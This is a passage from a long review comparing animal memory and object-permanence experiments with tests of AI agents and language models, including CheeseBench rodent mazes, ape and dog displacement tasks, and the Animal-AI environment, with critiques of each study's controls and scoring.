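| Delayed non-matching to sample | Choose what it did not see before | 80% |
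| Operant chamber | Press the lever that brings food | 90% |
| Shuttle box | Change compartments when a signal comes, before a shock | 70% |
| Place preference | Spend more time in the chamber that brought reward | 75% |

Bugaud tested thirteen language models. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average success rate, at 86.7%, followed by GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 at 82.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 81.1%. All four scored above the average rodent reference of 78.9%. The best of the six models with downloadable weights, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 68.0%, and an agent that moved at random scored 38.0%.

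The radial maze produced one of the widest gaps between proprietary and open-weight models. Opus 4.7 succeeded on 100% of trials and Opus 4.6 on 90%, while no open-weight model got above 10%. In the shuttle box, however, one open-weight model reached 95%, while most of the proprietary models managed only 10% to 40%, perhaps because they were slow to act on uncertain signals. General superiority therefore does not fully explain the proprietary models' advantage in the radial maze.

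Bugaud takes the radial-maze results to mean that the strongest models have largely closed a gap in working memory. That may be true, but the results would be much better evidence if the benchmark had included the controls that Olton, Samuelson and Cook used on rats.

### What the maps give away

The water maze shows the problem most clearly. *Dissociation between components of spatial memory in rats* (Schenk and Morris, 1985) describes the animal version, in which a rat swims in a pool of opaque water until it finds a platform just below the surface. The rat can't see or smell the platform, so it has to learn where the platform is relative to distant landmarks in the room. In the text version, a symbol on the map marks the platform. Bugaud acknowledges that a simple route-finding program that reads the symbol and walks to it succeeds every time. Marking the platform is equivalent to leaving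 the dog's food in plain view, so a good score is not evidence of spatial memory. The star maze also replaces a hidden goal with a visible marker.

Hiding the goal in a grid world is easy. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) uses a five-by-five grid, loosely based on the water maze, in which the agent cannot see where the reward is while it explores. At test, the reward is in a new place and the surroundings look different, so the agent cannot rely on a location it learned in training.

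Whether the radial maze tests memory depends on what the map shows after the agent has eaten the food in an arm, which Bugaud's description does not cover. If the map marks the food and each mark disappears once the food is eaten, the remaining marks show every arm still to visit, and an agent with no memory could get a perfect score by walking to the nearest one. If the marks stay, or the map never shows the food, the agent has to keep its own record of the arms it has visited. The open-weight models' poor scores don't show which version was used, because a model that steers badly could fail even if the map showed the remaining food.

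The penalty for revisiting an arm is also unclear. The agent is supposed to avoid going back, but Bugaud says the simplified maze leaves out an explicit revisit penalty. If a second visit only wastes time, an agent can go round all eight arms in order. The limit of 400 actions allows 50 per arm, which would be plenty unless the arms are very long. Cook and colleagues dealt with rats' habit of visiting arms in order by choosing the early arms for them.

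A pass-or-fail score also gives little information about the failures. Because only four arms have food, an agent can fail by entering an arm that never has any or by returning to one it has already emptied. Animal researchers count these errors separately. *Pannexin1 Mediates Early-Life Seizure-Induced Social Behavior Deficits*, a study of mice, classifies a first visit to an arm without food as a reference-memory error and a repeat visit to any arm as a working-memory error. A model that scores 10% could be excellent at tracking where it has been but fail because it hasn't learned which four arms have food.

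Even if the task needs memory, the agent may not need its notes. Its context window could cover 40 moves, with five past observations and up to eight actions after each. Bugaud says the agent must track its visits over 20 steps or more, so much of the answer might still be in the window. He never tested the agent without its notes. He did vary how much history one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, could see. It averaged 57.0% across the nine tasks with one past observation and 26.7% with ten, which suggests that a long record can confuse a small model.

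### Ten trials and an estimated rat

The headline averages have a different problem, which is that they favour the proprietary models. Bugaud ran every task in three views (an overhead map, a cropped map centred on the agent and a rough first-person picture) and counted only the view in which the model did best. This raises scores even when the view makes no difference, and it raises them more when there are fewer trials, because chance then affects each score more. If an agent succeeds half the time in all three views, its best score will be about 63% on average with ten trials per view, and about 56% with fifty. The proprietary models mostly had ten trials per view, while the open-weight models typically had fifty.

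The random agent ignores what it sees, so a better view cannot have helped it. It averaged 38.0% under the best-view rule, compared with 32.1% on the overhead map alone, and the extra six points are most likely luck. Bugaud estimates that using only the overhead map would lower the models' scores by 5 to 15 points without changing their order much. A drop of eight points would put Opus 4.7 just below the rodent reference.

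Small differences between the top models also mean little. Each model had 90 counted trials, ten on each of nine tasks, and Opus 4.7 succeeded on four more than Opus 4.6.

The perfect score in the radial maze needs the same caution. Ten successes out of ten give a 95% confidence interval that starts at about 72%, even before allowing for the choice of view. An agent with a true success rate of 62% in every view would still score ten out of ten in at least one view in about one of every 40 repeats of the experiment. Chance and the choice of view are far from enough to explain the gap between 100% and 10%, but they could explain the gap between 100% and the rodents' 70%, so it would be premature to say that the model outperformed the rats.

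It would be premature in any case, because no rodent ran these mazes. Bugaud estimated the reference figures from published learning curves, converting measures such as the length of a swim or the number of wrong holes into a success rate, and he describes them as order-of-magnitude estimates. They represent animals after several sessions of training, whereas the models started without any. The package page for *CheeseBench* gives the same nine percentages as the paper but credits five of them to different studies from those the paper cites. For delayed non-matching, both cite the same study, but the number of sessions the animals needed is listed as three on the page and thirty in the paper.

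The 70% figure for the radial maze is also strict, because it counts only trials in which the animal collected all the food without revisiting an arm. Cook and colleagues' rats usually needed about 13 to 15 choices to finish a 12-arm maze, where choosing at random would take about 37.

Most of the missing controls would be easy to add in software. The program could force the first few visits in random order, clear the old observations, and then offer one visited and one unvisited arm on a map that looks the same whichever arm was visited. It could also rerun the same trials with the agent's notes erased. *When Memory Lies* (2026) already makes a similar comparison. Its agents cross an eight-by-eight grid of safe ice and deadly holes with a stored description of the grid, a filtered version of it, or no description. Some cells change after the agent receives the description, so researchers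 can see whether the agent notices that an entry is out of date and whether noticing changes its route.

The same trick would work in the radial maze. An experimenter could edit the agent's note to list an unvisited arm as empty, then see whether the agent leaves the food there.

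## Hidden-object tests with animals

In a radial maze, the food stays in its cup until the rat eats it, so the rat only has to remember places. Outside the laboratory, prey runs behind a bush and comes out somewhere else, and other animals steal stored food. Psychologists hide food and then move it to test whether an animal can keep track of something that moves while hidden.

These tests go back to the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who studied object permanence by watching how babies search for things that disappear. In a test, object permanence means acting as though an object still exists somewhere while one cannot perceive it. *Object permanence in rooks (Corvus frugilegus)* (Cornero and Clayton, 2024) summarises the six stages Piaget described, which children complete by about the age of two. In the first two stages a baby doesn't search for hidden things. In the third it retrieves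 a toy that is partly covered, and in the fourth one that is fully covered. In the fifth it can follow a toy from one hiding place to another, provided it sees the toy go into each. In the sixth it can find a toy that someone moved while the toy was out of sight.

When babies can first find a fully hidden toy, they often make the A-not-B error. After finding the toy several times at place A, the baby watches someone hide it at place B, then reaches for A again. Piaget initially blamed an incomplete grasp of object permanence. But Barth and Call point out in *Tracking the Displacement of Objects* that babies make the same error when they can see the toy at B. Forgetting can't explain that, and babies may err partly because they have trouble stopping a reach that has worked several times.

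### Moving the food, the cups or the table

The procedures used with animals get harder as more things move.

| Test | What the experimenter does | What the animal has to work out | A simpler strategy that can also succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible displacement | Puts food under a cup in full view | The food is still there | Go where the food was last visible |
| Single invisible displacement | Carries the food to a cup inside a small container, leaves it there and shows that the container is empty | The food must be in the one place the container visited | Choose the last cup touched, or the cup beside the container |
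| Double invisible displacement | Does the same, but visits two cups | The food is under one of the two | Search the last cup touched, then the one next to it |
| Transposition | Hides food under a cup, then swaps the cups | The food travels with its cup | Keep watching the baited cup |
| Rotation | Hides food under a cup, then turns the platform | The food travels with its cup, even though the row looks the same afterwards | Keep watching the baited cup |

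An animal using the last-seen-place strategy, shown in the first row, goes to where the object was last visible and ignores any later movement. This always works for a visible displacement, however many hiding places the food passes through. In an invisible displacement, the animal goes to the spot where the small container first covered the food, which is empty by then.

If the experimenter leaves the small container beside the cup it has just visited, the animal can use a different shortcut and choose the cup nearest the container. This strategy fails if the experimenter removes the container, as Barth and Call did, or puts it next to another cup. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* controlled for animals choosing the last cup touched by having the experimenter also touch the cups that the container had not visited.

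In their study of rooks, Cornero and Clayton tried to rule out the remaining ways the birds could find the food without seeing it hidden. They stored the cups with the food every night so that all of them would smell of it, and checked separately that the birds could not find worms they had not seen hidden. The experimenter wore opaque sunglasses. She also tried to touch several cups before each choice, but could not always do so because some birds rushed forward and others took fright.

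Learning during the experiment is harder to prevent. Many animal studies use a scale of 15 tasks that the psychologists Uzgiris and Hunt designed for infants. An animal may spend many sessions working through the scale and get a reward for each correct choice. If the food always ends up in the last place visited, the animal has plenty of time to learn that. Giving very few trials can limit this learning, but it also makes individual scores unreliable. Barth and Call gave each subject 30 trials in all, with no more than seven on any one task.

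### What defeated the apes

*Object Permanence in Orangutans (Pongo pygmaeus), Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), and Children* (Call, 2001) tested five orangutans, seven chimpanzees and 24 children aged 19 or 26 months. Call set three containers in a row and used a small box to carry the reward under one or two of them. The apes and children solved every arrangement except the one in which the reward was hidden in the box and he moved the box under the two end containers, skipping the middle one.

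The box visits two of the three containers either way, so it isn't obvious why skipping the middle one should matter. In a second experiment, Call let the subjects see rewards go under two containers and then moved nothing. They still chose the empty container more often when it stood between the two full ones. So failing to follow hidden movements can't be the only reason that skipping the middle container causes errors. Call suspected that after opening one container, the subjects had trouble stopping themselves from opening the next one in line.

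Barth and Call repeated these tests in 2006 with seven chimpanzees, four bonobos, seven gorillas, six orangutans and 24 children aged about two and a half. When the experimenter moved the small cup to one of three larger cups, the apes chose the right one on 82% of trials and the children on 93%, while guessing would give 33%. These scores are weaker evidence than they look because the experimenter handled only that larger cup after the food disappeared, so the apes and children could have succeeded by choosing the last cup touched.

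The apes succeeded on 77% of trials when the small cup visited two neighbouring cups, but on only 54% when it visited the two end cups. The second result is no better than chance, which Barth and Call put at 50%. A random searcher would score 50% because it could try again after opening a visited cup that turned out to be empty. It would find the food on its first try a third of the time. Another third of the time, it would open the other visited cup first and then have an even chance of choosing correctly between the remaining two. Opening the unvisited cup would count as an error. The total is 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2.

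The apes had the same trouble when nothing moved. When two pieces of food were hidden in full view, they found both on 81% of trials if the food was under neighbouring cups, but on only 46% if it was under the two end cups. In the end-cup trials, their first choice was usually right, and most of their errors came on the second.

A memory problem could also produce this pattern if the ape remembers only roughly where the second piece is. Barth and Call discuss experiments by Beran and colleagues in which chimpanzees looked for two rewards in a row of five or seven containers. The chimpanzees did worst when a single empty container separated the rewards, and improved as the distance grew. Beran and colleagues took this as a sign of faulty memory, since an urge to open the next container should cause errors at any distance. Barth and Call compared errors on either side of the remaining reward,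 which should be equally common if memory is merely vague. In the 50 trials where this comparison was possible, the chimpanzees made 20 errors, 14 of them on the container between the two rewards and only five on the far side. Both explanations are probably partly right. The chimpanzees avoided the next container on 72% of those trials, so the urge to open it is not overwhelming.

Barth and Call's swaps and rotations are the most useful part of the study for separating memory of a place from tracking the food, because the food finished where it started in only some arrangements. The last column below gives the score a subject would get by always choosing the place where it last saw the food. Guessing would score 33% in every row.

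| Arrangement | Apes | Children | Last-seen-place strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baited cup swapped once | 85% | 33% | 0% |
| Baited cup swapped twice, ending somewhere new | 79% | 38% | 0% |
| Baited cup swapped away and back | 88% | 71% | 100% |
| Two empty cups swapped | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Half turn, food at one end | 44% | 21% | 0% |
| Half turn, food in the middle | 54% | 79% | 100% |
| Full turn, food at one end | 52% | 46% | 100% |
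| Full turn, food in the middle | 46% | 75% | 100% |

The apes followed the swaps well wherever the food ended up, so they can't have been relying on where they last saw it. Chimpanzees and bonobos made no errors on single swaps, while gorillas scored 79% and orangutans 67%. The children did much better when the food ended where it began, and they did worse than chance after a half turn with the food at one end. This is what one would expect if many of them went back to where they had last seen the food. Yet the same children scored over 90% when a small cup carried the reward to one cup or to two neighbouring ones, though only 54%, the same as the apes, when it went to the two ends.

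The overall score for rotation is almost useless as evidence of tracking. The apes averaged 49% and the children 47%, both significantly above chance, but a subject that ignored the rotation would have been right on four of the six trials, or 67%. The apes did not fit that pattern either. They scored only about 50% even when the food came back to its starting place, so the rotation itself seems to have confused them.

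Barth and Call suggest that tasks get harder as more things change place. On this account, only the food moves in an invisible displacement, the food and cups move in a swap, and the platform moves as well in a rotation. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain all the results. When the food is under the middle cup, a half turn of the platform leaves it in the same place, yet the apes found this harder than a swap that moved the food.

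Apes can follow rotations, although the 2006 results alone could suggest otherwise. An earlier study by Call, which used two cups instead of three, found that apes chose correctly 81% of the time after half turns. In *Great Apes Track Hidden Objects After Changes in the Objects' Position* (2010), apes performed above chance in every condition, and chimpanzees did best.

### Who passes when the controls are tight

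In 2014 Kelly Jaakkola reviewed several decades of claims that animals understand invisible displacement and found that most of the studies lacked adequate controls. Many did not use blind testing, and many had not excluded rules that an animal can learn by association, such as choosing the last cup touched. Where researchers had simplified the task, an animal could have followed a swap just by watching the baited cup continuously, without inferring where the object was. Jaakkola concluded that solid evidence remained only for great apes.

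Part of that evidence comes from two chimpanzees that took a single invisible displacement test with four extra controls. These controlled for following cues from the experimenter, choosing the first or last box visited, and choosing boxes next to the moving container. The chimpanzees showed no sign of using any of these strategies. Two animals is a small sample, but their results show that the test can still be passed with these controls in place.

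Irene Pepperberg, who had studied grey parrots for many years, disputed Jaakkola's conclusion about them. Jaakkola conceded that smell and cues from people may not be a concern with parrots. But she still wanted a study that adequately controlled for associative learning before crediting the parrots with understanding.

Pepperberg's 1997 study of grey parrots made a stronger case than most. Cornero and Clayton note that in many bird studies, the food in the multiple-displacement task always ends up behind the last screen visited. Pepperberg varied the location, so a parrot that always chose the last screen would have failed. The bird had to go by the point at which the experimenter showed an empty hand. Over enough rewarded trials, it could still have learned to choose the last screen visited before the hand came up empty, which is the kind of possibility that worried Jaakkola. A parrot following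 that rule must still remember where the hand was when it last held the food, so the dispute matters less for the question of memory. It is about whether the parrot also infers that the food has to be there.

Other animals also struggle with transposition. According to *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, cats, dogs, wolves, pigs, goats, dolphins and bears either fail these tests or may be using associative strategies to pass them, and only parrots and primates have conclusively succeeded. This assessment is more favorable to parrots than Jaakkola's. It is also more favorable to monkeys than the results in *Where's the cookie?*, where monkeys followed swaps better than dogs but less well than apes.

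Cornero and Clayton would add the rook, largely because of one bird. Five of their eight rooks took part, and only Leo completed the tasks. With two swaps among three cups, he was right on 19 of 24 trials. These included all six trials where only empty cups moved, ten of the 12 where one swap involved the baited cup, and three of the six where both did. Practice alone doesn't seem to teach this, since another rook got 41% right over 95 trials with a single swap and showed no sign of improvement.

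However, each cup had a dot of a different colour, so Leo could have remembered which colour hid the worm without following the swaps. His errors are slight evidence against this, because a bird that went by colour should do equally well however often the baited cup moved, but six trials are too few to rely on.

Leo's results on the task with three screens are less convincing. The worm was almost always behind the last screen, and he found it under the scoring rules on ten of 12 trials. In the controls, the experimenter dropped the worm earlier and showed him the empty container partway through, so he should have had no reason to search behind later screens. He responded appropriately in four of nine controls. Cornero and Clayton suggest that the controls had confused him. After several tricks, a bird may reasonably decide that the worm could be anywhere and keep looking, even if it understands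 object permanence. If so, controls placed among the ordinary trials can change the behaviour they are meant to explain.

### The container that misled the dogs

Dogs easily find food that they have seen someone hide, but their results with invisible displacement are much more mixed. Early studies reported that they could solve these tasks. Collier-Baker and colleagues added controls in 2004 and found that the dogs tended to succeed when the moving container ended up beside the correct hiding place. In a later experiment with 11 dogs, the experimenter sometimes stood behind a large barrier so that the dogs could not use her position as a cue. The dogs still searched mainly by where the container finished, and less by where the experimenter was.

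These controls ruled out an over-generous interpretation, but they did not explain why the dogs went to the container. Dogs may be unable to represent a hidden object's movements. Or the container, which recently held food and is now in view, may attract them so strongly that they go to it despite what they know.

In 2014, Müller and colleagues tested the effect of the carrying container separately from the need to infer where the food is. They used the container in visible displacement, where the dog sees where the food goes. The dogs did worse than they did without the container, so a dog may fail the standard invisible displacement test only because the container distracts it. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz use this case as an example of underestimating animals' abilities.

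Moving the hiding place itself removes the need for a separate container to carry the object, but the dog then has to resist searching where it last saw the object. In *Comparing dogs and great apes*, Rooijakkers, Kaminski and Call hid food under one of two cups and moved both. They varied whether the cups crossed paths and whether the empty cup ended up where the full one had been. The apes coped with all the arrangements. The dogs were strongly drawn to the place where they had last seen the food, especially when the empty cup now stood there.

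A rotating beam with a container at each end produces the same conflict. After a half turn, the empty container is where the full one was, and the room looks unchanged. In one experiment, seven dogs that watched a half turn chose correctly on 34% of trials, below the 50% expected from guessing. Another 13 dogs chose correctly on 82% of trials after watching a quarter turn, which leaves neither container in its old position. Dogs whose owners walked them halfway round a stationary beam scored 81%.

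Smell or a glance from the experimenter is unlikely to explain the good scores, since either would have helped just as much after the half turn. As a further check, the researchers used a screen to hide the quarter turn from six of the dogs, and their accuracy fell to 53%.

Zentall and Pattison draw on this work in *Now You See It, Now You Don't* to argue that dogs can understand an invisible displacement when the container holding the object moves, and that they remember the result over a considerable delay. The quarter-turn results make it hard to deny that the early failures led researchers to underestimate dogs. It is less clear that dogs understand displacement in Jaakkola's sense. A dog that associates one container with food and watches it make a quarter turn will go to the right place. But a half turn should be just as easy to follow by eye, so a dog that was only watching the container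 should not have failed it so badly.

Pigeons managed the half turn after training. Zentall and Raley (2019), in *Object Permanence in the Pigeon (Columba livia)*, first trained pigeons to find food in one of the two containers on a beam, but accuracy reached only about 70%. When they made the birds wait five seconds between the baiting and the choice, accuracy rose greatly, and the improvement carried over to quarter and half turns. If memory had been limiting the birds, the delay should have lowered their accuracy. It may instead have stopped them from rushing to a container before they had noticed which one held food. The result is not good evidence that pigeons understand objects better than dogs, which had far less training on the task.

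### Looking longer and searching worse

All these tests depend on the animal going to the right place. Violation-of-expectation tests instead measure how long the subject looks at each of two events, one ordinary and one apparently impossible. In the best-known version, a screen rotates towards a box behind it and either stops at the box or seems to pass straight through it. If the subject looks longer when the screen seems to pass through the box, researchers usually take this to mean that it expected the box to still be there.

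By this measure, babies are far ahead of Piaget's timetable. Barth and Call cite Renée Baillargeon's 1987 finding that infants as young as four months look longer at impossible events involving hidden objects. *Development of cognition in corvids* says infants successfully search for fully hidden objects at around eight to 12 months. Zentall and Pattison report that dogs also look longer when a screen seems to pass through an object. The dogs looked longer, too, when an object seemed to have changed colour or size behind a screen, which suggests that they remembered something about its appearance as well as its location.

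The two methods disagree partly because searching demands more. The baby has to plan a movement, carry it out and suppress any competing habit, and the A-not-B error shows how easily babies fail to suppress a habit. But clumsy reaching can't fully explain the disagreement. Two-year-olds, who reach perfectly well, often search in the wrong place for an object that has rolled behind a screen towards a solid barrier, yet much younger infants look longer when an object seems to have passed through such a barrier. Adult monkeys sometimes show the same mismatch between looking and searching.

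The two-year-old also has to search before seeing the result, and so must work out where the object stopped. The infant is shown the result and only has to notice that something is wrong. A memory could be good enough for that but too weak or too vague to guide a search.

Longer looking can have simpler explanations. A screen that swings all the way over moves more than one that stops halfway, and babies may just like watching the extra movement. Researchers can check this by showing the same full swing with the box out of the screen's path. If babies no longer look longer at the full swing, the extra movement was not the cause.

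Leo the rook responded in roughly the same way when Cornero and Clayton secretly replaced the worm he had seen with a peanut. He examined the peanut, left it, checked behind another screen and came back to examine it again, much as Tinklepaugh's monkeys had searched around a cup of unexpected lettuce. Cornero and Clayton find this compelling, and Leo does seem to have expected a worm. But on the next trial he hesitated and then took the peanut, and swapping in a mealworm had produced only slight reactions. Offering him a peanut he had watched them hide would help to show whether he was surprised or just didn't much like peanuts.

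## Hidden-object tests with learning agents in simulated arenas

A psychologist who hides a grape from an ape can assume that the ape wants the grape and can reach for a cup. An untrained software agent first needs a goal, a body, and a lot of practice at moving before a hidden-object test is worth running. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated laboratory that supplies all three.

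The arena is a fenced square 40 units wide, and the agent is a ball one unit across. It sees only through a single forward-facing camera. At each time step it can push itself forwards, backwards or not at all, and turn six degrees left, right or not at all, which makes nine possible actions. Green balls serve as food, and touching one earns a reward and ends the episode. Touching a red "death zone" loses the agent one point and also ends the episode. A time penalty takes the place of hunger. If the limit is T steps, the agent loses 1/T at every step, so an agent that reaches a ball worth 1 halfway through finishes with 0.5, and one that never finds anything finishes with −1.

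Researchers build the apparatus from walls, ramps, transparent barriers and blocks that the agent can push. They can switch the lights off, which replaces the agent's view with a black image. A second paper called *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version in which researchers can also freeze the agent at the start while everything else keeps moving. A frozen agent has to watch the food being hidden. It also can't turn towards the food and hold that position, which is how Hunter's dogs got through a delay.

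### Keeping the exam away from the lessons

AI researchers usually train an agent on many variations of a task and then test it on new variations. To a comparative psychologist, practice on similar mazes would spoil a test of navigation. Beyret and colleagues showed how much this matters by training two agents with the same learning algorithm. One practised on randomly generated two-by-two mazes, while the other practised getting around randomly placed walls and never saw a maze.

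| Test | Agent that practised on mazes | Agent that practised on random walls |
|---|---|---|
| Two-by-two maze | 99% | 64% |
| Three-by-three maze | 78% | 70% |
| Scrambled maze | 55% | 53% |
| Circular maze | 41% | 39% |

The first agent's lead shrank from 35 points to two in the circular maze, so most of what it had learned applied only to the kind of maze it had trained in.

For this reason, the organisers of the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics kept the test tasks secret until the competition was over. Entrants could train their agents in any arenas they liked. The test, now public as the Animal-AI Testbed, has 300 tasks with three variants each. The tasks are divided into ten levels, from fetching food in an empty arena to using tools, and Level 8 covers hidden objects. In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues had children aged six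 to ten play some of the same tasks, and the children did better than the best entries.

Training on the test tasks doesn't guarantee a good score either. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues trained two widely used learning algorithms, PPO and Dreamer-v3, on a curriculum that eventually included one variant of every Testbed task. PPO adjusts its policy directly to favour actions that have earned reward, while Dreamer-v3 also learns a model that predicts what will happen next from what has happened so far. Dreamer-v3 would have come 25th out of 64 in the competition, and PPO would have come 61st, one place behind an agent that acted at random. Across all the agents and the children, the odds of passing a level 8 task were about 30% of the odds of passing a simple food-fetching task.

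Level 8 is evidently hard, but a low score on it could have many causes. Voudouris, Donnelly and colleagues therefore introduced O-PIAAGETS, a much larger set of hidden-object tasks named after Piaget, in *Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment* (2022).

### Cups, holes and a rolling ball

The later studies draw on three families of O-PIAAGETS tasks. In the cup tasks, which come from a set of tests for primates, the agent watches a green ball drop behind one of three walls and then has to climb one of three ramps. Each ramp leads into an enclosure that the agent can't leave, so it gets only one choice. In the hole tasks, the agent stands at the top of a large ramp and watches the ball fall into one of four, eight or twelve holes in the floor. In the third family, which comes from experiments with day-old chicks, a ball rolls from the middle of the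 arena to one side and ends up behind a wall. In some versions, the lights go out while the ball is still midway between the two sides.

Each family has control tasks with much the same layout, but the ball stays in view because the walls are transparent or missing, or the holes are too shallow to hide it. Other tasks test basic skills, such as walking up a ramp or around a death zone, because an artificial agent may lack them.

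Neither of two simple shortcuts works in all three task families. An agent could pass the cup and hole tasks by going to where it last saw the ball, since the ball stays where it disappears. This fails with the blackout, because the ball was last visible in the middle, and an agent that goes there falls into lava (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023, *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*). An agent could pass many of the rolling-ball tasks by always going behind the largest wall, but this would not help in the cup tasks, where the three walls are equally wide, or in the hole tasks, which have no walls.

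The shortcut of going to the last-seen place requires the agent to remember that place, even if it has no idea that the ball still exists, while the shortcut of going behind the largest wall requires no memory. When only one wall is big enough to hide the ball, the agent can find it using only what it sees after the lights come back on, so those versions may test inference but not memory.

O-PIAAGETS has more than 13,000 hidden-object tasks and more than 250,000 basic ones, most of which differ only in details such as positions, sizes and colours. It has so many mainly because an agent could pass any single layout by habit. Burden and colleagues give the example of an agent that has been rewarded for going forwards a certain number of steps and then turning left. If the ball happens to be hidden there, the agent finds it without having tracked anything. Variants also show whether irrelevant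 details, such as the colour of a wall, affect the score. Running this many tests would be impractical with apes, but a program can run thousands easily.

However, adding more variants doesn't fix a flaw that they all share. If every cup task requires climbing ramps, an agent that can't climb them will fail every task for that reason.

### Ten learning agents and thirty children

Voudouris, Liu and colleagues ran the fullest comparison so far in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). They trained five pairs of agents, each made up of one PPO agent and one Dreamer agent, and gave each pair a different selection of training tasks. They then tested the agents on 4,202 tasks, 1,830 of which had a hidden ball. Thirty children aged four to seven played about 50 of the same tasks with a hand-held controller, including 38 with a hidden ball.

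The researchers also tested random agents and a heuristic agent for comparison. The random agents showed what aimless movement could achieve. The heuristic agent followed handwritten rules: approach any food in view, turn away from death zones, and go around walls. It couldn't remember an object it could no longer see, so it served as a no-history baseline that steered well and worked in a known way. Voudouris and colleagues decided that robust evidence of object permanence would require beating both kinds of agent.

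The table gives the percentage of tasks passed, first with the ball visible and then with it hidden. It leaves out four learning agents that each passed fewer than 5% of the hidden tasks in every family.

| Player and training | Basic tasks | Cups: visible / hidden | Holes: visible / hidden | Rolling ball: visible / hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 99 | 47 / 61 | 71 / 69 | 71 / 68 |
| Heuristic agent | 99 | 42 / 11 | 58 / 4 | 68 / 49 |
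| Random agents | 34 | 13 / 7 | 9 / 3 | 7 / 3 |
| Dreamer, basic tasks only | 80 | 4 / 2 | 44 / 4 | 13 / 7 |
| Dreamer, basic and all control tasks | 18 | 1 / 0 | 70 / 6 | 41 / 21 |
| Dreamer, basic, 300 control and 300 hidden tasks | 11 | 6 / 7 | 21 / 6 | 27 / 25 |
| Dreamer, basic, all control and 300 hidden tasks | 10 | 0 / 0 | 10 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| PPO, basic tasks only | 75 | 5 / 0 | 28 / 0 | 12 / 0 |
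| PPO, basic and all control tasks | 37 | 6 / 0 | 37 / 0 | 12 / 2 |

The cup results are almost useless for judging the learning agents' memory, because none of these agents passed more than 7% of the cup tasks even when the ball stayed in view, which is worse than moving at random. Cup tasks made up 1,512 of the 1,830 hidden-object tasks, so an overall score for hidden objects would mostly have measured how badly these agents handled the ramps. Without the controls, in which the ball stayed in view, that score would have looked like strong evidence that the agents forget hidden objects.

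The hole tasks are much more informative. The Dreamer agent trained on every control task did as well as the children when the ball was visible, but passed only 6% of the tasks when it was hidden. Part of that drop could be due to novelty, since the agent had practised on the shallow holes but never seen the deep ones. But the Dreamer agent trained only on basic tasks had practised on neither, and its pass rate still fell from 44% to 4%.

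If an agent reaches a visible ball on a share s of attempts, and picks one of n hiding places at random when it can't see the ball, it should pass about s/n of the hidden tasks. With three cups, the heuristic agent should have scored about 14% by guessing (42% divided by three), and it scored 11%. With the holes, the Dreamer agent trained on all the controls should have scored between 6% and 18% by guessing, depending on the mix of four, eight and twelve holes. It scored at the very bottom of that range, and so did the Dreamer agent trained only on basic tasks. With the rolling ball and two sides to choose from, these two agents should have scored about 20% and 6% by guessing, and they scored 21% and 7%. These results show no sign that either Dreamer agent used what it had seen before the ball disappeared.

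The heuristic agent has no memory of the ball, yet it passed 49% of the hidden rolling-ball tasks, more than the 34% the formula predicts for guessing. The largest-wall shortcut may explain this, since an agent that tends to go around whatever wall is in front of it will often come across the ball. The children beat it by only 19 points in these tasks, compared with 65 in the hole tasks, so the hole tasks should carry more weight as evidence of memory.

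One learning agent's results are harder to interpret. The Dreamer agent that had trained on 300 control tasks and 300 hidden tasks passed 25% of the hidden rolling-ball tasks and 27% of the visible ones, so hiding the ball barely affected its score. Object permanence should produce nearly equal scores like these, but this agent had practised on hidden tasks from the same families and may have learned routes that often lead to the ball. It also scored well below the heuristic agent, so it failed the standard that Voudouris and colleagues had set.

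More training often made the agents worse at the simplest tasks. Dreamer passed 80% of the basic tasks after training on those alone, but only 10% after the longest curriculum, which included them. Perhaps it lost early skills while learning later ones, though the study didn't test this. Training was also short, between two and ten million steps, whereas the winner of the Olympics trained for 70 million. The paper doesn't mention giving PPO a recurrent network. If the PPO agents had no memory, they could not have passed reliably, whatever they had learned about objects.

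Voudouris and colleagues concluded that advances in this kind of learning do not extend to object permanence, at least with the settings and curricula they used. That qualification is important because, although two competent Dreamer agents lost track of hidden balls in the hole tasks, several other agents were too clumsy for the test to provide much evidence about them.

The children's scores also depended on more than object permanence. Four-year-olds passed 68% of their tasks and seven-year-olds 86%, although only three seven-year-olds took part. Since children complete Piaget's stages of object permanence by about the age of two, the older children probably did better for another reason, such as skill with the controller. The children's low score on the visible cups, 47%, comes from a single task.

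### Language models in the arena

Later in 2024, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in the same arena in *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

The models controlled the ball by writing short scripts. "Go" moved it a given distance, "Turn" rotated it by a given angle, and "Think" let the model describe the scene and plan. After each script ran, the model received one image of the agent's current view, along with the agent's remaining health and reward. Mecattaf and colleagues ran each model three times on each of 40 Testbed tasks, four from each level. They compared the models' results with those of 59 children aged six to ten on the same tasks, and with those of the ten best entries to the Olympics.

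The language models passed some tasks in the two easiest levels and very few in the harder ones, with occasional successes in the hidden-object level. They never outperformed the top competition entries, and the children did convincingly better than the models overall. In a second experiment on the first three levels, the researchers added a worked example with pictures to the instructions. The example made no notable difference overall, although GPT-4o improved on two levels.

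Forgetting probably doesn't explain most of these failures, because everything the model had seen and written during an episode stayed in its context window, so it could look back at where the food had been. The bigger problem was how little it saw. A model that turned 180 degrees in one script could miss food at 90 degrees. If a ball rolled behind a wall while a script was running, the model would see the ball in one picture and not in the next, and would miss the movement that a child would have watched.

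The models also steered badly. They often lined up almost correctly with the food, went just past it, and had to turn round and try again. These retries used up scripts, and each model could write at most 30 per episode, while the children and the competition agents were limited only by time. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of controlling the agent may outweigh the cognitive difficulty of some tasks. Each hidden-object score also comes from only four tasks, without the matched controls that O-PIAAGETS has, so it is very weak evidence about whether the models could keep track of something out of sight.

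No one appears to have published results for a language model from 2025 or 2026 on the Testbed or O-PIAAGETS. Recent models do well on the rodent mazes in *CheeseBench*, but this is a poor substitute because those mazes are drawn as text and the agent doesn't have to steer a rolling body from pictures.

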